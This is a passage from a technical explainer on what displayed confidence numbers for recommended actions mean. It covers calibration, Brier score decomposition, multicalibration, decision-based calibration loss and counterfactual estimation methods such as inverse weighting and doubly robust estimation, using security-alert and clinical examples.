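A recommendation can also be stable without a large estimated advantage. Brill and colleagues call a decision confident when at least 83% of the models give the same recommendation, and uncertain when fewer than 67% do. Of all fourth-down decisions from 2018 to 2022, 48% were confident and 27% uncertain. Even among decisions with an estimated advantage below one percentage point, about 20% were confident.

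Coaches were more cautious than the models. On the confident plays, coaches agreed with the models 91% of the time when the models recommended a kick, but only 49% when the models recommended going for it. If the models are right, a score trained on coaches' choices would reproduce their excess caution.

### Lists and risk scores under FDA guidance

For legal reasons, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has to distinguish ranked options from probabilities. Software that supports doctors' decisions is not regulated as a medical device if it meets four criteria. One is that it supports or provides recommendations to a health professional, and another is that the professional can independently review the basis for them. Under the FDA's current, non-binding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (29 January 2026), a list of treatment options counts as recommendations whether or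 not the software ranks them, but a single specific diagnosis, treatment or directive does not.

*Your Clinical Decision Support Software*, an FDA graphic about the previous guidance, lists "risk scores" and "probability of disease or condition" among its examples of regulated devices. FDA now doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single output, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Its examples include a prediction of a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), a set of FDA training slides, marks this prediction as still failing the criterion on recommendations.

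Two law firms describe the change differently. According to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), software that gives a single recommendation can now qualify as a non-device. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), FDA has kept its reading of the law and only promised not to enforce it in these cases. FDA's wording supports Covington's account. Covington also notes that FDA never defines "clinically appropriate". The phrase is hard to apply to risk scores anyway, because a 15% risk of a heart attack isn't an option a doctor can choose.

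In several of FDA's examples, the regulatory treatment depends on the prediction's time horizon. The cardiovascular prediction becomes a regulated device if it covers the next 24 hours. FDA treats estimates of death within 90 days or a year of a lung transplant leniently, but not a prediction of death in hospital that uses near real-time measurements and is meant to trigger immediate care. FDA is concerned that a doctor in a hurry has no time to check the basis of the advice.

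The FDA accepts a prioritized list of cancer drugs that comes with the basis for the ranking and full reports of the studies behind it. It rejects a comparable list of depression treatments because the software doesn't provide the full reports or identify the studies that best match the patient.

These rules protect the doctor's judgment; they don't test whether a number is well defined. Ranking outputs by how well defined they are would often reverse the rules' order. "Death within 90 days of a lung transplant" specifies an action, an outcome and a deadline, so a hospital can count the deaths. A prioritized list of depression treatments has no outcome to count until its developer explains what "higher on the list" means.

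### A specification for a displayed confidence

Before anyone can check a displayed confidence as a probability, its designer has to specify five things:

- The action, precisely enough that two operators would do the same thing. "Go for it" covers plays with very different success rates, and "isolate the laptop" could mean now or after the employee has saved their work.
- The outcome, including how to count awkward cases. Suppose 30% of laptop alerts are false alarms and the team counts each of them as contained. Excluding them would lower isolation from 92% to 89%, but would lower watching from 40% to 14%.
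- The time horizon, including when the clock starts. An intruder who reappears on the third day doesn't affect a 24-hour success rate but would affect a one-week rate.
- The comparison, meaning the chance of the same outcome under a named alternative. A 92% chance is a strong argument for isolation if watching gives 40%, and a weak one if watching gives 90%.
- What people will do afterwards. "Keep watching" has one success probability if the team will isolate the laptop at the first new sign of trouble, and a lower one if nobody will look at it again until morning.

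With invented details, the full statement for the laptop might be: "Of 100 real intrusions like this one, the team will contain about 89 within 24 hours of the alert if it disconnects the laptop from the network now and then follows its usual investigation procedure. If it watches instead, and disconnects the laptop only when it sees new signs of activity, it will contain about 14."

That is too long for a badge. "Contained within 24 h: 89% (watching: 14%)" would fit, and the rest could go in the text shown when the analyst opens the card. The number of past cases behind the estimate should also go there, on a separate line, so that nobody mistakes the amount of evidence for the chance of success.

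## What calibration means and what it leaves out

Once a displayed confidence refers to a definite event, people can check it against results. The usual check is for calibration. Write p for the displayed number and Y for the outcome, with Y = 1 if the stated event happens and Y = 0 if it doesn't. The numbers are calibrated if

P(Y = 1 | p) = p

for every value of p that the software displays (the bar means "given"). On a calibrated laptop list, isolating the laptop contains the intrusion in 92% of the alerts where the list shows 92% beside that action, in 85% of those where it shows 85%, and so on.

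Calibration is a property of a set of cases, not of one recommendation. One laptop gives only one result, and either result is compatible with a score of 92%. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, Dawid (1982) saw this as an advantage, since nobody has to decide what the "true" probability of rain was on a given day. But two calibrated sources can disagree about the same case. In *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, Gopalan and Hu (2025) give the example of one forecast that puts tomorrow's chance of rain at 60% and another that puts it at 30%. Both can be calibrated, because each number is an average over a different set of days. Similarly, software that uses only the type of alert might show 92% for a laptop, while software that also uses the time of day might show 70%.

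Scores that are calibrated on one set of cases can be miscalibrated on another. *Lost in the Funnel* (Somani and Joshi, 2026) studied this in Microsoft's advertising business, where a model scores items and later stages filter, re-rank and auction them. The scores were calibrated when the model produced them, but not on the items left at the end. The selection caused this, not an error in the model. In a live test in two regions, the paper's correction cut the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between stated confidence and observed frequency, by 60–80% at the point of decision. Similarly, a security vendor's calibration figures for all its customers' alerts may not hold for one hospital, or for the alerts that reach a human analyst.

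### A score that rewards honest numbers

Much of this theory began with weather forecasting. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau wanted a way to grade forecasters that they couldn't game by "hedging", which meant forecasting something other than what they believed. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed averaging the squared gap between the stated probability and what happened:

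Brier score = average of (p − Y)²

The score runs from 0 to 1 in this form, which is now the usual one for yes-or-no events, and lower is better. Brier also added the squared gap for "no rain", so his figures are twice as large. His ten sample forecasts scored 0.19, or 0.095 on today's scale. It rained 30% of the time, and a forecaster who gave that chance every time would have scored 0.42, or 0.21 on today's scale.

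To see why hedging doesn't pay, suppose a forecaster believes the chance of rain is q but announces p. The score they should expect is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster can't change the last term, and the term before it is zero only when p = q, so the forecaster does best by announcing the probability they believe. Statisticians call a score with this property a *proper scoring rule*. Some reasonable-looking scores are not proper. If the Weather Bureau had averaged the plain gap instead of its square, a forecaster who believed in a 60% chance would expect a score of 0.48 for announcing 60% and a better score, 0.40, for announcing 100%. A vendor that tuned its software on that score would push its percentages towards 0 and 100.

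Brier also compared 85 forecasts with the weather that followed. When the forecast chance of rain was 80% or more, it rained only half the time. He concluded that the forecaster should adjust the probability scale, but added that matching the observed frequencies would not be enough to make forecasts useful. The forecasts also had to give high or low probabilities often enough to distinguish rainy days from dry ones.

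### The Brier score in three parts

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy separated these two requirements by splitting the Brier score into parts. Suppose the software uses a limited set of displayed values, P₁ to P_K. Of N cases in total, nₖ get the value Pₖ, and a share fₖ of those succeed. The overall success rate, or base rate, is f. Then

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

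- calibration error = Σ (nₖ/N)(Pₖ − fₖ)²
- resolution = Σ (nₖ/N)(fₖ − f)²
- uncertainty = f(1 − f)

Resolution measures how much the groups' success rates differ from the base rate, so it is one measure of discrimination. Uncertainty depends only on the cases, so it is the same for every system tested on them. Meteorologists call the calibration error "reliability", which is confusing because a higher value is worse.

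Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* derives the formula with little algebra. The calibration error is how much the Brier score improves when every displayed number is replaced with the success rate observed for it. The uncertainty is the score when every number is replaced with the base rate instead. Resolution is the difference between the scores from these two replacements. Bröcker's *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) showed that other proper scores split the same way.

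Take a security team for which isolating a laptop contains 60% of intrusions. In half of the alerts the intruder has only just arrived, and isolation works 90% of the time. In the other half the intruder has probably stolen a password already, and it works 30% of the time. Three systems each display a success probability for isolation:

| System | Displayed for new intrusions | Displayed for older intrusions | Calibration error | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
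|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0 | 0.240 | 0.240 |
| 90/30 | 90% | 30% | 0 | 0.090 | 0.240 | 0.150 |
| 99/50 | 99% | 50% | 0.024 | 0.090 | 0.240 | 0.174 |

The flat system is perfectly calibrated, since 60% of the cases it marks 60% succeed. But it is useless for choosing, because it gives every laptop the same number, which the team could have got from last year's totals. The 99/50 system is overconfident in both halves, by 9 and 20 percentage points. However, it ranks the cases as the 90/30 system does, so it has the same resolution, and its Brier score is much better than the flat system's. A buyer who compared only calibration error would choose the flat system over the 99/50 system.

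That would usually be a mistake, because calibration is easier to repair. As the meteorologists Zhu and Ebert explain, a statistical correction can in principle always fix calibration, but it can't add resolution. A table that turns 99% into 90% and 50% into 30% would make the 99/50 system identical to the 90/30 system. No table can do this for the flat system, because it would have to turn 60% into 90% for some laptops and 30% for others when they all have the same score.

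### Lists with several actions

A ranked list has several numbers, and they can be calibrated in more than one sense. *Classifier Calibration* (2021) and *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) describe three versions for classifiers that pick one correct label out of several. For a list in which each action has its own success probability, the equivalents are:

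- Top option only: of the cases where the top action shows 80%, the top action succeeds in 80%.
- Each action separately: of the cases where "reset the credentials" shows 80%, resetting succeeds in 80%, wherever it stands on the list, and the same holds for every other action.
- All actions jointly: of the cases where the software shows the same complete list of numbers, each action succeeds as often as its number indicates.

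Checking only the top option is the most common and least demanding approach, but it can hide errors that cancel out. Suppose the top action always shows 80% confidence. Half the time it is isolation, which succeeds in 90% of those cases, and half the time it is a credential reset, which succeeds in 70%. The confidence is calibrated on average, but the analyst also sees which action is recommended, and 80% is wrong for both actions. *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2021) therefore proposes a stricter check, called top-label calibration, that groups cases by both the top option and its confidence. Other researchers use the same name for the looser check, so a vendor that reports top-label calibration should explain which check it ran.

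Calibrating each action separately still doesn't guarantee that the list is in the right order. Suppose the software always shows 80% for isolation, and shows either 75% or 40% for a reset, each in half of the alerts:

| Displayed list | Isolation succeeds | Reset succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate 80%, reset 75% | 70% | 75% |
| Isolate 80%, reset 40% | 90% | 40% |

Isolation is shown at 80% and succeeds in 80% of all cases. Resets shown at 75% succeed 75% of the time, and those shown at 40% succeed 40% of the time. The top option is calibrated too, since it is always isolation. Yet in half of the alerts, a reset works more often than isolation but is ranked below it. Only the joint check would reveal this problem, because it measures how often isolation succeeds for each score shown for the reset.

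Checking joint calibration takes a huge amount of data. If the software rounds each percentage to the nearest ten, three actions can produce 1,331 different lists and five can produce 161,051, and the team needs many past cases of each. Gupta and Ramdas describe the check as infeasible for classifiers with even four or five labels. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) proves that the number of cases needed grows exponentially with the number of labels, even just to tell a perfectly calibrated classifier from a badly calibrated one. *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (Zhao, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes one compromise, decision calibration, which requires the numbers to be right only for a stated family of decisions.

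### Groups that an average hides

Errors can also cancel out between groups of cases. Suppose the software shows 80% confidence in isolating each of 2,000 laptops, half of them in the office and half at employees' homes. Isolation contains the intrusion on 950 of the office laptops and 650 of the home laptops. That is 80% overall, so the calibration report is perfect, but the score is 15 points too low for office laptops and 15 points too high for home laptops. An analyst who mostly handles home laptops would find the software overconfident.

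Gopalan and Hu give a medical example in which a prediction of disease risk is calibrated for the whole population but wrong for patients with a certain medical history. If those patients are a small fraction of the data, the errors in their predictions barely affect the overall figure.

Dawid had already proved that a forecaster whose probabilities are consistent with one another must expect to be calibrated both overall and on any infinite series of days, provided each day is chosen without knowing its outcome. He thought this counted against the theory, since real forecasters are rarely so well calibrated and know it. For example, a forecaster who always gives the long-run frequency of rain is calibrated overall, but if rain is more common after a wet day, the forecast will be too low on days that follow rain.

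*Multicalibration*, which computer scientists introduced in 2018, turns this idea into a requirement for software. The designer picks a collection of groups, and the numbers must be calibrated within every one of them:

P(Y = 1 | p, the case belongs to group g) = p, for every group g in the collection

The groups can overlap. A laptop can belong to "home laptops", "finance department" and "alerts at night" at once, and its confidence score has to match the record of all three groups. This is stricter than fitting a separate correction for each group, which would give that laptop three different scores.

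With the right groups, multicalibration also rules out useless systems. If the collection includes new intrusions and older intrusions, the flat system fails because its 60% is wrong in both groups. Gopalan and Hu report more generally that multicalibration over a rich enough collection of groups ensures accurate predictions, which ordinary calibration doesn't. Data and computing power limit what multicalibration can do. The designer can include only groups that the software can recognise from its inputs, and a group with a dozen past alerts provides too little data for a reliable check. A multicalibrated 92% is still an average over a group, though usually a more relevant one.

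### Acting on a calibrated number

Calibration simplifies decisions, because a person who has only the displayed number can treat it as the true probability. Gopalan and Hu state this as a theorem, which covers any set of options and any payoff that depends on the option chosen and on Y. The rule is to choose, for each displayed p, the option that would have the highest average payoff if the chance of Y = 1 were p. If the numbers are calibrated, no other rule for turning the number into a choice has a higher average payoff. Conversely, if this holds for every set of options and payoffs, the numbers are calibrated.

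To prove the first half, we can group the cases by displayed number. Any rule based only on the number treats all the cases marked 30% alike. Exactly 30% of them succeed, so the best choice for the group is the one that is best at a 30% chance of success. The same argument works for every other number.

Suppose that containing an intrusion is worth 100 points. The team can isolate the laptop, or it can call in outside specialists who always contain the intrusion but cost 60 points. Calling them is worth 40 points, so isolation is better whenever its chance of success is above 40%. An analyst who takes the displayed numbers at face value gets these results:

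| System | The analyst isolates | Average points expected | Average points obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | Every laptop | 60 | 60 |
| 90/30 | Only in new intrusions | 65 | 65 |
| 99/50 | Every laptop | 74.5 | 60 |

Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2025) call the two benefits of calibration "no surprises" and "no regrets" in *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making*. With the flat and 90/30 systems, the analyst gets the average result they expected from the numbers and couldn't have used those numbers better. With the 99/50 system, the analyst expects 74.5 points but gets 60, and would have done better to treat "50%" as a reason to call the specialists. The flat system also yields only 60 points, because even the best use of an uninformative number doesn't achieve much.

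Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]*, sets out the theorem's conditions. The decision maker must care about the average payoff. Someone who wants a payoff they can rely on in, say, 95% of cases instead needs a set of outcomes that is very likely to include the real one. The theorem also compares only rules that use the displayed number alone. An analyst who has heard from the employee that the "intruder" was a colleague fixing the laptop should act on that, however well calibrated the 92% is. The choice is best on average over the cases that share a number, but not necessarily in each case. Finally, the numbers have to be calibrated on the cases the analyst handles, which may differ from those the vendor tested.

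### Measuring miscalibration by what it costs

Real systems are never perfectly calibrated, so it matters how much a given error affects decisions. ECE doesn't measure this, because it treats a gap of 10 points as equally bad wherever it falls. *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (Hu and Wu, 2024) describes a forecast that gives a 40% chance of rain on half of the days, when the real frequency is 20%, and 60% on the other half, when it is 80%. The ECE is 0.2, which is large. But a person who takes an umbrella whenever rain is more likely than not would make the same choices with the correct numbers, because each one would stay on the same side of 50%.

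Hu and Wu therefore measure miscalibration by lost payoff. For one decision, the loss is the average payoff a person would get by acting on the observed frequency for each displayed number, minus the average payoff from acting on the displayed numbers themselves. For the 99/50 system and the choice about specialists, the loss is 65 − 60 = 5 points. If using the specialists subtracted 40 points instead of 60, the analyst should isolate only when the chance is above 60%, so the displayed 50% would lead to the right choice and the loss would be zero.

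The vendor usually doesn't know its customers' payoffs, so Hu and Wu take the worst case. Their *calibration decision loss* (CDL) is the largest average loss from trusting the numbers, over all decisions whose payoffs lie between 0 and 1. For the 99/50 system, the worst decision is an even bet on whether isolation will work. When the system displays 50%, an analyst who bets on success wins 30% of the time but would win 70% by betting on failure. The analyst therefore loses 0.4 per bet in half of the cases, which makes the CDL 0.2. The vendor could then tell every customer that trusting the numbers will lose them, on average, at most 20% of the difference between their best and worst payoffs.

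Murphy's calibration error is also a loss of this kind. Gopalan and Hu show that it equals the payoff lost in a task where a person states a probability and receives 1 minus the squared difference between that probability and Y.

CDL and ECE are related by the inequalities

ECE² ≤ CDL ≤ 2 × ECE

and both extremes can occur. If a system always displays a number just below 50% when the real rate is 60%, the ECE is about 0.1, but a person who bets on the likelier result wins 40% of the time instead of 60%, a loss of 0.2. (Hartline, Wu and Yang (2025), in *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making*, give the upper limit as ECE without the factor of 2, which this example contradicts.) At the other extreme, suppose a system's numbers are spread evenly over the scale and all 5 points too high. The ECE is 0.05, but the CDL is under 0.003. For any one decision, the error matters only when the cut-off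 lies between the displayed number and the real one, which is rare when the numbers are spread out.

Tiny errors near a cut-off can lead to wrong decisions. Hartline and colleagues describe a forecast that gives a 50.01% chance of rain on days when it never rains and 49.99% on days when it always does. Changing each number by a hundredth of a point would make the forecast calibrated, but as it stands, a person who takes an umbrella above 50% is wrong every day. CDL cannot be estimated from any finite sample of outcomes if almost every displayed number is different. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) replaces it with a measure for people who, roughly speaking, round the number before acting on it.

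All of these results assume that the decision doesn't change Y. Carrying an umbrella doesn't change whether it rains, but isolating a laptop is supposed to change what the intruder does next. The theorem still works if Y stands for whether isolation *would* contain the intrusion, a fact that is already settled when the team decides. With three actions, there are three such facts about every laptop, and the team directly learns at most the one for the action it takes.

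## Success probabilities for actions that were not taken

A *counterfactual outcome* is what would have happened under an action that nobody took. For example, if an analyst isolated a laptop, the team never sees whether a credential reset would have worked. Recommendations depend on these outcomes because the operator sees the numbers before choosing and wants to know what each action would achieve on this laptop. But the software learns from records that contain outcomes only for the actions someone chose, usually for a reason.

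Let A be the action the team took, and let Y(a) be the outcome that would follow if it took action a. The recorded outcome Y is the one that belongs to A. The same action therefore has two success probabilities:

| Logged success rate | Counterfactual success probability |
|---|---|
| P(Y = 1, given A = a) | P(Y(a) = 1) |
| How often a worked in the cases where operators chose it | How often a would work if operators took it in every case |

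The two agree if operators choose actions at random. They can differ widely if operators choose according to how bad the case looks, as good operators do.

### A ranking that the records reverse

Suppose a team has records of 1,000 severe and 1,000 mild intrusions. Its analysts isolated 90% of the severe ones and 10% of the mild ones, and kept watching the rest.

| Action | Severe cases contained | Mild cases contained | Logged success rate | Rate if applied to all 2,000 |
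|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate | 540 of 900 (60%) | 95 of 100 (95%) | 63.5% | 77.5% |
| Keep watching | 30 of 100 (30%) | 810 of 900 (90%) | 84% | 60% |

Isolation works more often than watching in both easy and severe cases, but watching has the higher logged success rate because analysts mostly chose it for easy cases. Statisticians call this *confounding* because severity influenced both the choice of action and the result.

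Software that ignored severity could display 63.5% for isolation and 84% for watching. Both figures are calibrated to the records, since 63.5% of the logged isolations and 84% of the logged watches ended in containment. They would probably stay calibrated on next month's records if the analysts kept choosing in the same way. But they rank the actions wrongly, because isolating every laptop would have contained 1,550 of the 2,000 intrusions, while watching every laptop would have contained 1,200. The analysts contained 1,475 by using their judgment.

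van der Laan, Ulloa-Pérez and colleagues (2023), in *Causal isotonic calibration for heterogeneous treatment effects*, describe the general problem. A model that gives every case the average logged result for its action is perfectly calibrated for each action separately, yet the difference between its two numbers is usually a bad estimate of what the action achieves. In the laptop example, that difference suggests that isolation lowers the containment rate by 20.5 percentage points, when it really raises it by 17.5.

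Observed outcomes can also make an accurate model look miscalibrated. *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (2019) considers models that predict outcomes under a baseline action, such as doing nothing special. If staff intervene in the riskiest cases and the intervention works, many of the predicted bad outcomes never occur, and the model appears to overestimate the risk. The paper therefore defines calibration against the outcome under the baseline action, whether or not staff took it. The same problem affects prediction sets, which list several possible outcomes instead of giving one number. *Counterfactual Online Conformal Prediction Under Adaptive Logging* (2026) proves that sets tuned to logged outcomes can miss their stated coverage for the action itself.

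### Recovering the 77.5% by inverse weighting

If the records include severity, the team can correct for it. *Inverse weighting* gives a case more weight the less likely its action was, so that the 1,000 isolated laptops stand in for all 2,000:

1. Estimate how likely analysts were to isolate each kind of laptop. This probability, called the *propensity*, is 0.9 for severe cases and 0.1 for mild ones.
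2. Give each isolated laptop a weight of 1 divided by its propensity, which is 1.11 for a severe case and 10 for a mild one.
3. Add up the weights of the isolated laptops where the team contained the intrusion. The severe cases contribute 540/0.9 = 600 and the mild ones 95/0.1 = 950.
4. Divide the total, 1,550, by all 2,000 cases. The result is 77.5%.

The same steps for watching give 30/0.1 + 810/0.9 = 1,200 out of 2,000, or 60%. In symbols, with e(a, x) for the probability that operators choose action a in a case with features x,

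estimated P(Y(a) = 1) = (1/N) Σ Yᵢ / e(a, Xᵢ)

where the sum covers only the cases in which operators chose a.

Each isolated mild laptop represents ten mild laptops, so the estimate relies heavily on a few cases. If one of them had turned out differently, the estimate would change by half a percentage point, nine times as much as for a severe case. By the usual formula for effective sample size, the 1,000 isolated laptops provide about as much information as 360 equally weighted ones. If analysts had isolated only ten of the mild laptops, each would have a weight of 100 and could change the estimate by five percentage points.

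Estimation errors also do the most damage when propensities are small, because mistaking 1% for 2% halves a very large weight. *Calibrated and Conformal Propensity Scores for Causal Effect Estimation* (2023) therefore calibrates the propensities, which helps avoid extreme weights.

### Two assumptions, and how they fail

Inverse weighting assumes that the records include every factor that influenced both the choice of action and the outcome. Among laptops with the same recorded features, the ones analysts isolated must be no easier or harder to save than the others.

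This assumption often fails in security work. For example, an analyst might phone an employee, learn that a stranger claiming to be from IT had asked for a password, and isolate the laptop without recording why. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) notes that adjusting for such an unobserved reason is infeasible.

The possible error is large. If nobody had recorded severity in the example, the team would know that isolation worked on 635 laptops and failed on 365, but not how it would have turned out on the 1,000 that were not isolated. Without further assumptions, isolation's success rate across all 2,000 laptops could be anywhere from 31.75% to 81.75%, and watching's from 42% to 92%. Collecting more records of the same kind would not narrow these ranges. Asking analysts to record why they chose an action might, though busy analysts will not record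 everything.

The other assumption is that operators sometimes take each action in every kind of case. This fails when a rule dictates the action. If the team's handbook requires isolation for all ransomware, there are no ransomware cases that were only watched, so there are none to weight more heavily. Similarly, a hospital that never isolates the computers attached to its scanners has no record of what happens when it does. Any number displayed for these untried actions is extrapolated from other cases, and an operator can't tell this from the badge.

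De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) argue in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that standard corrections often fail when data include outcomes only for the actions taken, even if every relevant variable is observed. They propose using consistency among experts to fill in some of the missing outcomes. This is reasonable if experts agree because they are right, but it would also preserve any mistake they share.

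The two assumptions are hard to meet together. The more details the team records to capture every reason for choosing an action, the more often it will find that some narrow kind of case always received the same action.

### Doubly robust estimates

A team could skip the weights and build an outcome model, which predicts how often isolation works for each kind of laptop, then average its predictions over all 2,000. This is less sensitive to a few heavily weighted cases, but any error in the model goes straight into the answer. *Doubly robust* estimation combines the two approaches. It starts with the outcome model's prediction for every case, m(x, a), and uses the weights to correct the model's errors on the cases where operators took the action:

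estimated P(Y(a) = 1) = (1/N) Σ [ m(Xᵢ, a) + (1 if Aᵢ = a, otherwise 0) × (Yᵢ − m(Xᵢ, a)) / e(a, Xᵢ) ]

Suppose the outcome model predicts a 63.5% chance of containment for every isolated laptop, but the propensities are correct. For the isolated severe laptops, the model predicts 571.5 containments and there were 540, a shortfall of 31.5, which becomes 35 after weighting. For the isolated mild ones, it predicts 63.5 and there were 95, an excess of 31.5, which becomes 315 after weighting. The net correction is 280 containments in 2,000 cases, or 14 percentage points, which raises the estimate from 63.5% to 77.5%.

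| Propensities for isolation | Outcome model for isolation | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Correct (90% and 10%) | Wrong (63.5% for every laptop) | 77.5% |
| Wrong (50% for every laptop) | Correct (60% and 95%) | 77.5% |
| Wrong (50% for every laptop) | Wrong (63.5% for every laptop) | 63.5% |

Doubly robust estimation, an older statistical method, needs only one of its two models to be correct. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2011) applied it to software that chooses actions, such as in online advertising. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (Dudík, Erhan and colleagues, 2015) proved that the estimates are accurate when either model is good, even if it isn't perfect, and found that they have lower variance than estimates from earlier methods.

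The 2011 paper remarks that past choices are usually easy to model. That is plausible when software made the choices, as on an advertising platform, but less so when analysts with different habits made them. The method also cannot correct for unrecorded reasons behind those choices. If nobody records severity, both models are wrong, and the team gets the 63.5% in the last row.

### Causal isotonic calibration

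An operator comparing two actions needs to know how much more often one works than the other. van der Laan and colleagues define calibration for this difference. Let τ be the predicted gain from an action over its alternative. The predictions are calibrated if

average of Y(1) − Y(0), given τ = t, equals t

for every predicted gain t, where Y(1) is the outcome with the action and Y(0) the outcome without it. Of the laptops for which the software predicts a gain of 30 points from isolating, isolation must raise the containment rate by 30 points on average.

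No laptop ever reveals its own Y(1) − Y(0), so the method substitutes a number that can be calculated from the records:

χ = m(x, 1) − m(x, 0) + (a − e) / (e(1 − e)) × (y − m(x, a))

Here e is the propensity for isolation, a is 1 if the analyst isolated the laptop and 0 if not, and y is what happened. For severe cases, with e = 0.9, the four possible records give these values:

| What happened | Number of severe laptops | χ |
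|---|---|---|
| Isolated, contained | 540 | 0.74 |
| Isolated, not contained | 360 | −0.37 |
| Watched, contained | 30 | −6.70 |
| Watched, not contained | 70 | 3.30 |

A gain of −6.70 is impossible for one laptop, since the probability of success can't fall by more than 100 percentage points. But the average over all 1,000 laptops is exactly 0.30, the true gain. Because χ is doubly robust, the average is correct if either the propensities or the outcome model is correct.

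The remaining steps resemble ordinary recalibration. The software sorts the cases by predicted gain and fits the values of χ with a curve that never falls as predicted gain rises (*isotonic regression*). Where neighbouring groups have averages in the wrong order, it merges them and uses each merged group's average χ as the new prediction. The method therefore changes the predicted gains but keeps their ranking, except where merging creates ties. van der Laan and colleagues chose this method because an earlier study of real experiments had found that predicted gains were often badly calibrated but still ranked groups correctly.

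The software should fit the curve on different cases from those it uses to estimate the propensities and outcome model. A variant called cross-calibration avoids wasting data by rotating the roles of several subsets, then takes the median of the resulting predictions.

The method's squared calibration error has two parts. The first shrinks in proportion to n^(−2/3), where n is the number of cases used for calibration, so eight times as many cases cut it to a quarter. The second depends on the product of the errors in the two models. It disappears if the team knows the propensities because it assigned actions at random, however bad the outcome model is. In simulations with 1,000 to 10,000 cases, the method greatly reduced the calibration error of random forests and boosted trees, but made little difference for simpler models that were already well calibrated.

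### Sequences of actions

"Keep watching" is rarely a single action. The analyst watches, looks again after an hour, and may then isolate the laptop. The value of watching now therefore depends on later choices, and the team in the records may have made those choices differently. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in each situation, and the *value* of a situation is the total reward expected from following that policy.

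van der Laan and Kallus (2025), in *Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, adapt calibration to such values. Let V be the predicted value now, R the next reward, V′ the predicted value of the next situation and γ the discount factor. The predictions are *Bellman calibrated* if

average of R + γV′ under the policy, given V = v, equals v

For example, among all situations that the software values at 70 points, the next reward plus the discounted value of the next situation must average 70. A team can check this one step at a time without waiting for every incident to end.

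The requirement is weak because it compares predictions partly with other predictions, and errors can cancel among situations with the same predicted value. Van der Laan and Kallus prove that the error in the predicted values is at most a constant times the sum of the calibration error and the error that no relabelling of the original predictions could remove. The constant includes a factor of 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ is 0.99. Their correction groups situations by predicted value, replaces each group's value with the group's average of a doubly robust estimate of R + γV′, and repeats this with the new values.

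The calibration method was tested on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with 11 policies and 20 random splits of the data. The best version cut calibration error to 77–79% of its original level, depending on the measure. The squared error of the predictions barely changed (100.2% of its original level), and neither did the error in estimating each policy's overall value (97.8%). In simpler simulations, where the scale of the values was deliberately distorted, squared error fell by up to 37%. Calibration thus helped most when the values were informative but on the wrong scale.

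*Bellman Calibration for Marginalized Importance Weighting in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a later paper by van der Laan and Kallus (2026), calibrates the weights instead. For a sequence of actions, the weight on a situation and action is how often the new policy would reach that pair divided by how often it appears in the records. The average error in a policy's estimated value fell from 2.99 to 0.71 across 960 paired comparisons on simulated robots, and from 0.176 to 0.110 across 160 on a task of balancing a pole on a cart.

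Calibration increased the error in two cases, which the averages don't show. The error rose by 16.8% where the records overlapped least with what the new policy would do. The robot error of the method that was most accurate before calibration more than doubled, from 0.465 to 1.03. Calibrating weights that are already good could therefore make the results less accurate.

Morimura (2026), in *Error-Guided Bellman Calibration for Semi-Offline Value Estimation*, identified another limit of Bellman calibration, which is that it gives the same correction to all situations with the same predicted value, even if some of the predictions are too high and others too low. On three simulated robot tasks, it increased the average error. Morimura instead used a small sample collected under the new policy to learn where the predictions went wrong, and grouped situations by their predicted error. This reduced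 the error on all three tasks, although simply adding the predicted error to the original value did about as well on two of them. All of this evidence comes from simulations, which don't include recording failures such as an analyst forgetting to log a phone call.

### Cases with no outcome at all

When an analyst dismisses an alert about a laptop, often nobody examines the machine, so the team doesn't learn whether an intruder was there. Machine-learning researchers call this the *selective labels* problem. A closely related problem in medicine has an older name, verification bias. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces it to work in 1983 on patients who receive a definitive test only if a doctor already suspects disease.

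Courts also can't observe the outcomes of actions they did not take. A tool may predict whether a defendant would miss a court date if released, but *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that detaining the defendant before trial makes it impossible to check the prediction.

Suppose a team receives 1,000 alerts, investigates 400 and dismisses the other 600. It finds that 240 of the investigated alerts, or 60%, are real intrusions. The share across all 1,000 could be anywhere from 24%, if every dismissed alert was false, to 84%, if every one was real. Software that learned only from the investigated alerts would probably overestimate the chance that the dismissed ones are real.

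One common remedy is to fill in the missing outcomes with predictions. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) describes a version for lending called reject inference, which uses the records of accepted loan applicants to predict how rejected ones would have behaved. This works only if accepted and rejected applicants with the same recorded features behave alike, which inverse weighting also assumes.

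Another remedy is to ask experts to guess the outcomes that were not observed. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) studies predictions of neurological recovery, where treatment decisions determine whose recovery doctors observe. It tests the predictions against real outcomes where these are certain and against experts' guesses where they are not. The guesses are better than nothing, but they may reflect the same beliefs that led doctors to the original treatment decisions.

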